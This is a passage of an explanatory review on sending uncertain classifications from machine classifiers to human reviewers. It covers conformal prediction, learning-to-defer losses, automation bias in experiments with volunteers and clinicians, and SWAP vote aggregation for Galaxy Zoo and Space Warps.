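*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses a simple version of conformal prediction. For each labelled image in a calibration sample, the program calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. To make sets that contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, the program sorts the scores from a sample of 99 images from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the limit q. The set for a new image includes every answer whose score, calculated the same way, is at most q.

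Suppose q is 0.70, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.30 to be in the set. A galaxy with probabilities of 0.67 for "smooth", 0.24 for "features or disk" and 0.09 for "star or artifact" gets the set {smooth}, and the project keeps it. A galaxy with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets both "smooth" and "features or disk" and goes to a person. With a lower q, a set can also be empty. Singh and colleagues send those images to people too, since no answer fits them well.

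The method works because the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It is therefore no higher than q in at least 90 cases out of 100, and in those cases the set contains the right answer. This holds however good the classifier is, though a poor one produces larger sets. The method requires exchangeability, which means that the new image and the calibration images could be put in any order without changing the probabilities. If the classifier assigns lower probabilities to the correct answers for images from a new telescope, more than 10% of the scores can exceed q.

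The 90% applies to all images, not just the ones the machine keeps. Consider 1,000 galaxies and a question with two possible answers. If the machine gives both answers for 400 galaxies, those sets must contain the right one. The 600 galaxies it keeps can then include all 100 permitted mistakes, which is an error rate of 16.7%. A project that needs a ceiling on that rate should use Geifman and El-Yaniv's method or one like it.

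Rare classes are again a problem. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 15 collections of tabular data, such as records of credit card fraud and truck failures. On the most unbalanced collections, the sets contained the right answer for fewer than 1% of rare cases, even though they met the overall target. Calculating a separate q for each class raised the figure for rare cases by an average of 61.7 percentage points. This version guarantees 90% within every class, and it still holds if a class becomes more common, as long as the images within each class stay the same.

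The method needs enough examples of each class, however. A 90% guarantee takes at least nine calibration images of mergers, and a 99% guarantee takes at least 99. With fewer, the program must include "merger" in every set, which sends nearly everything to people. Larger sets for rare classes also mean more reviews. Singh and colleagues therefore calculate the highest review cost, including the cost of human errors, at which the method still saves money. If handing over 20% of cases reduces the average cost of the machine's mistakes from 0.08 to 0.02 per case, a review is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.06/0.20, or 0.30.

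### Learning whom to ask

So far the classifier has been trained without regard to the people who help it, which can waste some of its capacity. Suppose a simple network cannot learn to classify both spirals and mergers well, and people are excellent at spirals. The network should then concentrate on mergers, but ordinary training would fit it to both. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, cites an argument that confidence thresholds are generally not the best choice unless the classifier is already the best possible one. This is consistent with Franc and colleagues, who show that a threshold on the true chance of error is best for a given classifier, because the argument Mao cites is that a different classifier might work better with the same people.

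Learning to defer trains the classifier and the hand-over rule together. Each training example needs an image, its correct answer y and a person's answer m. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add one more output to the network, for "defer". After softmax, the loss for one example is

L = −log p_y − 1[m = y] log p_defer,

where p_y is the probability of the correct answer, and 1[m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Training lowers the loss by raising p_y. If the person was right, raising p_defer lowers it too. The network hands over an image if "defer" has a higher probability than any answer.

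To see why this works, let η_y be the chance that answer y is correct for a given image, and a the chance that the person is right. The expected loss is

−Σ_y η_y log p_y − a log p_defer.

The weights η_y add up to 1, so including a brings the total to 1 + a. The loss is lowest when each probability is proportional to its weight, which gives p_y = η_y/(1 + a) and p_defer = a/(1 + a). "Defer" therefore has the highest probability exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the classifier's best answer. If that answer has a 0.8 chance of being correct and the person has a 0.7 chance, the answer gets a probability of 0.47 and "defer" gets 0.41, so the classifier labels the image. If the person's chance is 0.9, the answer gets 0.42 and "defer" gets 0.47, so the image goes to the person. This is Chow's rule with human error included and c set to zero. Mozannar and Sontag note that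 a penalty for asking the person can be added.

Their loss is consistent, which means that a network would make the best possible hand-over decisions if it minimised the loss perfectly, with unlimited data and no restriction on what it could learn. Real networks have limited data and capacity. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe a later proof that minimising this loss might not find a network that makes the combined system perfect, even if one of the chosen type exists. They provide losses that avoid this problem when the system can choose among several experts.

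### Whether the extra training is worth it

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. To simulate one typical person, they drew a label at random from each image's answers, which was right 95.2% of the time. The program had human answers for only 5,000 of its 55,000 training images. For one version, they trained a separate network to predict which of the remaining images people would get wrong. Another version first learned to classify, then used the 5,000 images to learn when to defer. The comparison method trained one network to classify and another to predict whether the person would be right, and deferred to the person when the second was more confident.

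| Method | Overall accuracy | Images kept by the machine | Accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, human errors predicted | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Joint training in two steps | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Separate confidence estimates | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

Joint training gave the highest accuracy but sent people more than twice as many images as using separate estimates. If asking a person counts as more than about 0.04 of a mistake, the total penalty is lower in the last row than in the first. The training ignored the penalty for asking, so this doesn't show which method would be better if both took it into account. The separate method also used predictions of human accuracy, so the table does not compare joint training with a plain threshold.

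Joint training had the largest advantage when data or model capacity was limited. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate estimates. In a test on artificial data with classifiers that could only draw straight boundaries, it beat separate estimates by 6.4 percentage points, but only with a modified loss that ignores the correct label wherever the expert was right. The standard, consistent loss did no better than separate estimates in that test.

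Mao, Mohri and Zhong extend the method to several experts by giving each one its own output and cost. A project could then send ordinary spirals to volunteers and possible lenses to astronomers. They also study a two-stage version, which leaves an existing classifier unchanged and learns only where to send each image. This would suit a project that already has a good classifier.

Standard training procedures need every expert's answer to every training image, so adding experts makes training more expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer answers. For each training image, a program picks one expert at random. It is more likely to request that expert's answer if the hand-over rules still under consideration give different results for the image. Answers that the program was unlikely to request get more weight, so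 that the selection does not bias the result. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert answers, but it still needed the correct label for every image.

A person might also do better with more information, such as a deeper image of the same galaxy. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a program to choose both the expert and the information the expert receives. They show that a consistent loss can still use incomplete records inefficiently. To address this, they estimate how often each option fails when one reference expert is right and when that expert is wrong. If an option fails 10% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, and the reference expert is wrong 20% of the time, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. Every record that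 includes the reference expert's result helps with this estimate, even if other answers are missing.

These two studies mainly compare ways of learning from human records, so they don't show how much a project would gain from learning to defer instead of using a plain threshold. Singh and colleagues compared their conformal method with confidence-based rejection and found lower costs under realistic review budgets, but they used no images and did not train the classifier and the hand-over rule together. The case for learning to defer is strongest when people's strengths differ clearly from the machine's and the project has records that show it. Otherwise, a threshold with a good estimate of human error is simpler and may do nearly as well.

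A threshold is also easier to adapt when staff change. If an expert who is right 90% of the time on some type of image leaves, and the replacement is right only 70% of the time, a network trained on the first expert's answers will keep sending those images to the second. With a threshold, the project can change h without retraining. The two-stage method requires relearning only the hand-over rule. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this problem. The problem may matter less for Galaxy Zoo, where individual volunteers come and go but the combined answer of a large group could be fairly stable.

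Galaxy Zoo has millions of human answers, but they would be hard to use for learning to defer because the method requires a correct answer that is independent of the person's answer. If the volunteers' majority counts as correct, the majority is always right and the program learns to defer every image. One option is to treat the majority of about 40 votes as correct and train the program to predict when five volunteers would reach the same answer. Another is to use experts' classifications as the correct answers, which would also reveal mistakes that most volunteers share.

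### Who gets the errors

Average accuracy can rise while results get worse for some groups. Suppose a classifier mislabels 90 of 900 common galaxies and 10 of 100 rare ones, an error rate of 10% for each. The project hands over 200 images, including many of the rare ones. People reduce the errors on common galaxies from 90 to 30, but they don't recognise the rare type, and errors on it rise from 10 to 20. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 5%, while the rate for rare galaxies doubles.

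Mozannar and Sontag found a large effect of this kind in a test on 24,783 tweets, which people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They simulated an expert who was about equally accurate for all authors, and used another program to estimate which tweets were in African-American English. The share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged differed between tweets in African-American English and other tweets by 22.6 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for the expert. When the system chose between the classifier and the expert by confidence, the difference rose to 44.9 points, so the system must have wrongly flagged at least 44.9% of the harmless tweets in one group.

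A second simulated expert made more mistakes on tweets that were not in African-American English. This expert was less even-handed, with a difference of 8.4 points, but the combined system's difference was only 15.1 points. The fairness of a combination therefore cannot be predicted by testing the classifier and the people separately. Joint training did not reduce the difference significantly.

This result comes from a single collection of tweets with simulated experts, so the size of the effect may be very different for images and real people. The cause could be the same, though. If a classifier makes high-confidence mistakes about one group and low-confidence mistakes about another, a confidence threshold sends people mostly the mistakes about the second group, and lowering the overall error rate does not correct this.

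A project can check for the problem by measuring each group's error rate after human review. In a galaxy survey, the groups might be near and distant galaxies, or bright and faint ones. A random audit of 1,000 images would include only about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the survey, so small groups need their own samples.

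## How well people do on the images they are handed

The rule for handing images to people depends on how often people get those images wrong. In experiments, people often do badly on these images, and their accuracy also depends on what they know about the machine's answer.

### Whether people and networks find the same images hard

Deferral works best if people and networks struggle with different images. To find out whether they do, researchers need images that many people have labelled. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) provided about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. It found that networks of the time did not show human-like uncertainty unless trained on these labels.

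*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* compares the labels, known as CIFAR-10H, with the predictions of eight networks. It also uses FER+, a collection of faces in which up to ten people labelled each expression. The rank correlation between people's disagreement and a single network's uncertainty was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* reports similarly weak correlations of at most 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, 0.35 on a set of photographs with added noise, and about zero on a third collection.

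These correlations cover all the images, including the many that a network would keep. The results are different for the doubtful images. The table shows how often at least one person disagreed with the others, based on the counts in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*

| Images | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| All eight networks agreed | 60% | 59% |
| The networks disagreed | 85% | 88% |

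When many people vote on an image, even rare mistakes will often produce a dissenting vote. If each of 50 people clicked the wrong answer 2% of the time, they would all agree on only 36% of perfectly clear images, almost exactly the share of CIFAR-10H images with full agreement.

Vote entropy, which measures people's disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, is less sensitive to stray clicks. Suppose a project kept only the images on which the eight networks' average confidence was above 0.95 and handed the rest to people. Average vote entropy on the kept images was 0.057 for CIFAR-10H and 0.156 for FER+. The averages for the whole collections imply values of about 0.17 and 0.33 for the remaining images, so people disagreed two to three times as much about the images they would be handed.

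The researchers were more worried about images on which the networks agreed but people did not, because nobody would review them. These made up 50.4% of CIFAR-10H and 33.5% of FER+. Most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 such images in CIFAR-10H, but on 103 of the 1,195 in FER+, or 9%. When people and networks were both divided, most of the networks were wrong 36% of the time.

The overlap may grow as networks improve. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that more accurate networks tend to make their remaining mistakes on CIFAR-10 images that people disagree about. Training a network on several human labels per image, as Galaxy Zoo does, also brings its uncertainty closer to people's. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, this training raised the correlation between the two from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H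 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on the noisy photographs.

### An experiment with deferred wildlife images

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested people on images that a classifier had deferred. The photographs came from Snapshot Serengeti, whose automatic cameras take a picture when something moves nearby. Wind and heat also trigger the cameras, so the task was to say whether a photograph contained an animal. The classifier, an ensemble of networks, deferred about 1% of the images. It was 97.8% accurate on the images it kept and 57.7% accurate on those it deferred.

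The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images. They chose the images so that the classifier was right about half of them. Each person saw 20 images in each of four conditions, and the order and allocation were random.

| Message with the image | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The classifier deferred | 61.9% |
| The classifier's guess | about 56% |
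| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that the paper gives for pairs of conditions.)

Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Individual volunteers had been about 96% accurate on ordinary images from the same project. Some of the gap may come from differences between experienced volunteers and online recruits, but these images were clearly much harder.

People also tended to fail on the same images as the classifier. Without seeing its guess, they were right about 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than a coin toss. If these rates held for all the deferred images, people would get about 60% right, compared with the classifier's 57.7%. The researchers had chosen the deferral rule because volunteers' earlier labels suggested a clear gain.

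Telling people that the classifier had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think that people may have realised that the image was difficult and concentrated harder. But participants did not know that all 80 images were deferred, so they may have assumed that an image without the deferral message was easy and spent less effort on it. If so, the benefit could be smaller in a queue where every image carries the message.

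### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. In the wildlife experiment, people who saw only the classifier's guess were right about 41.9% of the images it had misclassified, compared with an average of 50.6% in the other conditions. Seeing the guess influenced people more when they were unsure, raising their agreement with the classifier by 11.6 percentage points when their confidence was low and by 4.5 points when it was high.

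Correct guesses helped, but by less. Compared with no message, seeing the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If the classifier is right about a share p of the deferred images, showing its guess changes people's accuracy by

5.1p − 8.7(1 − p)

percentage points. This is positive only if p is above 0.63. The classifier's accuracy on deferred images was 57.7%, so showing its guesses would have done slightly more harm than good. Part of the reason for the asymmetry is that people already agreed with many of the correct guesses and had less room to improve.

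The break-even point would differ in other projects, partly because it depends on how much people trust the machine. Before the test, participants practised on ten images, and the classifier was right about nine of them. Its accuracy then dropped to about half without warning. Reviewers in a real project could be misled in the same way if they knew only the machine's overall accuracy.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect among 259 clinicians. Each clinician read descriptions of nine hospital patients with severe breathing problems and chose treatments for three possible causes. On the conditions used for the main comparison, 62% of their decisions were correct without a machine's help, and 50% were correct when they saw its wrong predictions.

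Other clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than those working without the model. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the experiment tests the message and not a real confidence score.

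People can also seem to benefit from a machine's suggestions while adding little of their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text questions and the language model GPT-5-mini. On the questions where the model was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, only 0.6 percentage points above the model's. They had mostly adopted the model's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but did not improve significantly where it was wrong.

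Across the whole collection, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have added at most 8.9 points to the model's accuracy. The actual rules, some of which used people's own confidence, added 0.4 points.

### Showing a short list of answers

A machine can also use conformal prediction to show people a list of possible answers, which gets longer when the machine is less certain. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, recruited 600 people to label ImageNet photographs. Each person labelled 16 images and could search all 1,000 categories. One group had no help, and the others saw the machine's top guess, its top ten guesses or a conformal list.

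Most of the images had heavy blur, snow or frost added. The table shows people's accuracy on the hardest of these, grouped by the length of the conformal list.

| Help | Shorter lists (average 30 labels) | Longer lists (average 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top guess | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten guesses | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal list | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The top guess reduced accuracy in both columns. The conformal list nearly doubled accuracy in the first column but made no difference in the second. The top ten guesses contained the right answer for about 60% of the images in the first column and 20% in the second, which probably explains why they raised accuracy in the first and lowered it in the second. On damaged images that were easy for the network, the top guess worked better than either list. People were right 89.6% of the time with the top guess, 85.7% with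 ten guesses and 79.5% with the conformal list.

People without help did much better in the second column, even though the network was less certain about those images. A difference like this makes deferral worthwhile. However, each column covers only ten images, so another selection might give a different result.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) used much shorter lists. A third of the 450 participants in their main trial classified photographs of household objects, each shown for 0.22 seconds. The conformal lists averaged 1.7 labels out of a possible 20, while a comparison group saw the network's top three guesses. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about 94% to 95% of the time.

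People were more accurate with conformal lists than with three guesses or no help, on average by 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations of individual accuracy, respectively. They were not significantly more accurate with three guesses than with no help. People with conformal lists were also more accurate than the network's top guess, which was right 83.3% of the time. In two text tasks, however, the model alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

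The lists helped people most when they contained a single label, but a project that uses the lists for deferral would leave those images to the network and show people the rest. The average benefit across all images therefore probably overstates the benefit in a review queue. In the trial, people with no help also did worse on images with longer lists.

A stricter design lets people choose only from the list. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) says that experts using such classification systems have been more accurate than either the experts or the classifier alone. But people cannot give the right answer if it is missing from the list, as it may be for an unfamiliar image. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions that researchers do not yet deeply understand how these lists support people's decisions.

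### Rare objects and fatigue

People searching for something rare tend to miss more of the examples that appear. Deferral can help by making those examples more common in the queue. Roughly 30% of the Serengeti photographs contain an animal, compared with 46% (603 of 1,297) of those the classifier deferred in Bondi and colleagues' test set. But if a galaxy classifier confidently labels most gravitational lenses as "smooth", few will reach the queue, and volunteers could look at thousands of galaxies without seeing a lens.

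The size of the effect is hard to judge from the wildlife experiment, because Bondi and colleagues balanced the images with and without animals. A galaxy project could measure it by adding images of known lenses to the queue, at a rate of 1 in 20 for some volunteers and 1 in 200 for others, and comparing how often each group missed them. At the lower rate, volunteers would need to make 20,000 classifications to see a known lens 100 times.

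Reviewers also spend more effort per image when the easy images are removed from their queue. Cresswell and colleagues found that people took longer on images the network was less certain about, whether or not they had help. Bondi and colleagues assumed about 1 second for an easy wildlife image and 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult one. They estimated that deferral would reduce human work from 302 hours a month to about 3. But reviewing all 109,000 images would take 302 hours only if each took 10 seconds. If the easy ones took 1 second, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, and deferral would remove 99% of the images but only about 91% of the work.

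Neither experiment shows how fatigue affects accuracy after hours of difficult images, because the wildlife task took 20 to 30 minutes and Zhang and colleagues' participants took about 20 minutes on average. To measure this, a project could insert similar test images early and late in volunteers' sessions. It would need to compare the same people at both times, because those who continue for hours may be better than those who stop early.

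### Designing the review queue

The evidence favours hiding the machine's top guess on deferred images unless tests show that the guess is right often enough to help. Galaxy Zoo has another reason to hide it. If volunteers saw the network's guess before voting, it would influence their votes, and the network would then learn to repeat its own mistakes. Showing a conformal list would cause a similar problem.

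It is less clear whether to tell people that the machine deferred. Telling them improved accuracy on wildlife images but led clinicians to miss more treatments. Volunteers who know a network was unsure about a galaxy might look more carefully, or they might become more reluctant to report faint features. A project could test this by telling a random half of its volunteers and comparing the two groups' answers on galaxies that also have deeper images.

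Adding easy images could give people a rest and make rare objects more common in the queue. With one easy image for every four hard ones, people classify 25% more images, but the work takes only 2.5% longer if an easy image takes 1 second and a hard one takes 10. None of the experiments above compares queues with and without easy images, so the benefit is a reasonable guess. The wildlife results also suggest that adding easy images could make people concentrate less, because they would not know which images are hard.

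Images with known answers let a project measure human error and give people feedback. Cresswell and colleagues gave every participant 20 practice examples and showed the correct answer after each response. They cite research finding that training is the most reliable way to get good answers from online recruits, but their own trial had no untrained group for comparison. The known images must be as hard as the ones deferred to people, or the measured error rate will be too low.

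Known answers for hard images are difficult to get, but astronomers can sometimes get them with a better telescope. They could then show volunteers the older, shallower image of a galaxy whose shape is clear in the deeper one. If volunteers misclassified 30 of 100 such galaxies, the estimated error rate would be 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

A "can't tell" option separates answers people know from those they guess. If people in the wildlife experiment either knew the answer or guessed at random, an accuracy of 58.4% would mean that they knew it for only about 17% of the images. With the option, a reviewer could give reliable answers for those 17% and mark the rest unresolved. Real reviewers are rarely completely certain or completely ignorant, and some might use the option to avoid difficult images.

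A "not sure" option is most useful when only one person reviews each image, because without it a guess looks the same as a confident answer. When 40 volunteers vote on a galaxy, an even split already shows that they could not settle it. Adding the option would also change the vote fractions, as happened when Galaxy Zoo changed the possible answers to its question about bars, so the new votes would not be directly comparable with the votes the network trained on. A project can avoid this by keeping the original question and asking separately how sure the person is.

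## Combining many people's answers into one

Suppose each person has a 65% chance of classifying a certain galaxy correctly. If a project asks several people who answer independently and takes the majority answer, the result is right 76% of the time with five people, 85% with 11 and about 98% with 41. Extra votes make the result less accurate if each person is more likely to be wrong than right. When each person has a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right 37% of the time with 11 people and 26% with 41.

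A single vote also doesn't show how ambiguous an image is. One answer of "smooth" looks the same whether 95% or 55% of volunteers would have agreed with it. Project organizers therefore need several votes on a doubtful image, and they have to decide how many to collect.

### When to stop asking

Galaxy Zoo 2 collected about 40 votes on most galaxies, more than the clear ones need. If the first 21 of 40 votes are all for "smooth", the other 19 cannot change the majority. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) define a stopping rule as a procedure that takes the answers so far and either accepts a result or asks one more person.

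Stopping rules save the most work on clear images. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (2013) analyses a rule whose expected number of answers grows at most roughly in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the gap between the shares of the two leading answers. A galaxy that splits volunteers 55:45 (a gap of 0.1) could therefore need about 64 times as many answers as one that splits them 90:10 (a gap of 0.8).

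An evenly split image could stay in the queue almost indefinitely, so projects often limit the number of answers per image. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) gives ten answers per item as an example. *Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes a program that gives more weight to reliable people's votes. The program requests another person's vote only if that vote could reverse the weighted majority or bring it close to a tie.

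### How SWAP updates a probability

SWAP, the Space Warps Analysis Pipeline, combines a stopping rule with a measure of each volunteer's accuracy. Marshall, Verma and colleagues (2015) developed it in *Space Warps* to search about 430,000 images for gravitational lenses. They mixed in images with known answers, either simulated lenses or images that experts had checked and found to contain no lens. After classifying one of these, volunteers immediately learned whether they were right. These images made up two in five of the images shown at first and one in ten later.

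The program uses the known images to build a table of hit rates for each volunteer. For Galaxy Zoo's opening question, the table would contain the share of featured galaxies that the volunteer correctly called featured, and the share of other galaxies that the volunteer correctly called not featured. Someone who recognised 14 of 20 featured galaxies would have a hit rate of 0.70. To allow for small numbers, Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1)*, calculate the rate as

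(number right + 1) / (number seen + 2),

which gives 15/22, or 0.68. A newcomer who has seen no known images starts at 1/2.

Every image starts with a probability P of being featured. If a volunteer with hit rates a (for featured galaxies) and b (for the others) votes "featured", Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

P_new = aP / [aP + (1 − b)(1 − P)].

If a is 0.63, b is 0.65 and P is 0.5, the new probability is 0.315/(0.315 + 0.175), or about 0.64. This becomes the value of P for the next vote.

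Repeated votes are easier to follow using the odds, P/(1 − P). A "featured" vote from one of these volunteers multiplies the odds by a/(1 − b), which is 1.8. A vote against multiplies them by (1 − a)/b, or 0.57. If the project accepts "featured" at a probability of 0.99, the odds have to rise from 1 to 99. Eight "featured" votes in a row are enough, since 1.8⁸ is about 110. If the lower threshold is 0.004, ten consecutive votes against would reach it. One vote for and one against almost cancel out, so accepting "featured" takes about eight more votes for than against.

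These volunteers vote "featured" for a featured galaxy 63% of the time and against it 37% of the time, so its lead grows by an average of 0.26 per vote and takes about 30 votes to reach eight. More accurate volunteers need far fewer votes. If two people with hit rates of 0.95 both vote "featured", the probability that the galaxy is featured rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and then to 0.997.

A volunteer who is right half the time doesn't change the probability, and neither does one who calls every galaxy featured. The program learns to reverse the answers of a volunteer who is always wrong, which makes that volunteer as useful as one who is always right.

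Lens searches start from a much lower probability because lenses are rare. Marshall and colleagues began at 0.0002 and set an upper threshold of 0.95 and a lower one of 0.0000001. Volunteers with hit rates of 0.63 and 0.65 would need to vote "lens" 20 times in a row to bring an image to the upper threshold.

### What the hit rates leave out

With an individual hit rate for each volunteer, the Space Warps program found about 90% of the simulated lenses in both the first stage and a harder second stage, with few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues instead gave every volunteer a fixed hit rate of 0.75, the program found fewer than 80% in the first stage and fewer than 60% in the second.

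However, the program gives a volunteer the same chance of recognising a faint lens as a bright one. In *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI* (2020), another Space Warps search, 90% of the easy simulated lenses finished with a probability above 0.5, but only a third of the hard ones made the list of promising candidates. If most volunteers miss a faint lens, the program counts each "no" as independent evidence, and the estimated probability that the image contains a lens keeps falling. Space Warps volunteers could also read a forum discussion of an image before voting, so their votes were not strictly independent.

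Some errors come from chance. Marshall and colleagues inspected a sample of the simulated lenses that the system had missed, and attributed about 60% of these misses to inexperienced volunteers, whose votes moved the probability of a lens up and down in small, nearly random steps. More rarely, an error came from a mistake by a volunteer with a very high hit rate. One image without a lens had already received 20 votes when a wrong answer from such a volunteer sharply raised its probability.

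Projects can also estimate volunteers' reliability without expert labels or other known answers. *Cosmic Collisions I* (2026) describes a galaxy project that first calculates the share of votes for each answer, then weights volunteers by their agreement with others and the number of images they have classified. It recalculates the shares with these weights and repeats until the results stop changing. This method could give more weight to volunteers who make the same common mistake. A few people's weights strongly affect the results, since 44 of at least 4,742 volunteers made 37.6% of the classifications.

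### Replaying Galaxy Zoo 2

In *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*, Beck and colleagues tested SWAP on votes that Galaxy Zoo 2 had already collected. They used only the first question and combined "star or artifact" with "features or disk", so that each galaxy was either featured or not. Because Galaxy Zoo 2 had not shown volunteers images with known answers, professional astronomers classified 3,496 of the galaxies, with at least five astronomers for each. SWAP processed the volunteers' votes on these galaxies first, then the other votes day by day in their original order.

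SWAP started every galaxy at a probability of 0.5 and settled it once the probability rose above 0.99 or fell below 0.004. After 92 days of votes, it had settled 226,124 of the 285,962 galaxies, with a median of 9 votes. Its answer matched the majority of all Galaxy Zoo 2 votes for 95.7% of the settled galaxies. In the original project, only about 48,000 galaxies had received 30 votes by that point.

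This comparison is unfair to Galaxy Zoo 2, which needed many votes on each galaxy partly so that enough volunteers would reach the later questions. Beck and colleagues therefore calculated how many votes the opening question alone would need if every galaxy received the same number. Matching the final majority for 95% of galaxies would take at least 35 votes per galaxy. Ten votes per galaxy, about the same total as SWAP used, matched it for fewer than 90%. SWAP therefore needed about 30% as many votes as giving every galaxy 35.

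To find out how much the individual hit rates contributed, Beck and colleagues simulated volunteers who all had the same two hit rates, 0.63 and 0.65. The median rose to 30 votes, and they concluded that weighting the volunteers reduces the work by a factor of three. But their simulation also made every galaxy equally hard, while real volunteers nearly all agree about the clearest ones, so some of the saving probably comes from those galaxies. Better estimates of the real volunteers' hit rates might save more votes, though, because half of them had classified only one or two of the astronomers' galaxies.

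In 69% of SWAP's disagreements with the majority, the share of votes for "featured" (including "star or artifact") was between 0.4 and 0.6, close enough that chance could easily have decided the majority. Others arose because SWAP can classify a galaxy from the votes of just two highly rated volunteers, and even they are sometimes wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of votes. In a later lens search with images from the Euclid telescope, Walmsley and colleagues required at least six votes before rejecting an image.

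The starting probability also affects the labels. When Beck and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8, the number of settled galaxies changed by only about 1%, but 6% of the galaxies settled in every run got different labels in different runs. A value of 0.35, close to the actual share of featured galaxies, worked best.

### Adding a machine

Beck and colleagues then added a random forest, a set of decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the data. The forest's probability is the average of the trees' probabilities. It used five measurements of each galaxy, including how symmetrical it was and how strongly its light was concentrated in the centre, rather than using the images directly. The team called the combined system Galaxy Zoo Express.

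The forest trained every night on the galaxies SWAP had settled so far. By day 12 its accuracy had levelled off, and the program applied it to the roughly 230,000 remaining galaxies. A galaxy left the queue if the forest estimated its probability of being featured as at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Volunteers kept voting on the rest, and the forest classified them again on later nights.

| | SWAP alone | SWAP and random forest |
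|---|---|---|
| Days of votes | 92 | 32 |
| Galaxies settled | 226,124 | 210,803 |
| Votes used | 2,298,772 | 936,887 |
| Agreement with the majority | 95.7% | 93.1% |
| Featured galaxies labelled as featured | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| "Featured" labels that matched the majority | 86.7% | 83.2% |

(The last three rows cover only the settled galaxies.)

Adding the random forest saved 60 days and about 1.4 million votes. But the number of galaxies whose label differed from the majority vote rose from about 9,700 to 14,500, even though the combined system labeled fewer galaxies.

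Volunteers settled about 112,000 galaxies and the random forest about 98,000. The forest settled more than 70,000 of these when it was first applied. After that it added few, and volunteers again settled most of the galaxies. Volunteers settled more than half of all the featured galaxies, compared with 20% for the forest. The forest's confidence was rarely high enough to remove featured galaxies from the queue. Volunteers and the forest each settled about a third of the other galaxies.

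A live project might not do as well as this simulation. The program had the votes on the astronomers' galaxies from the start, while a live project would learn its volunteers' hit rates gradually. Its volunteers would also see harder galaxies as the easy ones left the queue, which could affect their accuracy. And the simulation covered only one yes-or-no question. If a galaxy leaves after nine votes, six of them for "features or disk", at most six people have said whether it is edge-on, and fewer may have reached the question about a bar.

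In the supernova search described in *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (2017), Wright and colleagues applied SWAP to volunteers' votes. The search needs human votes on every image. According to Beck and colleagues, the final score was the average of the human and machine scores, so neither score alone determined the result.

### Galaxies that SWAP did not settle

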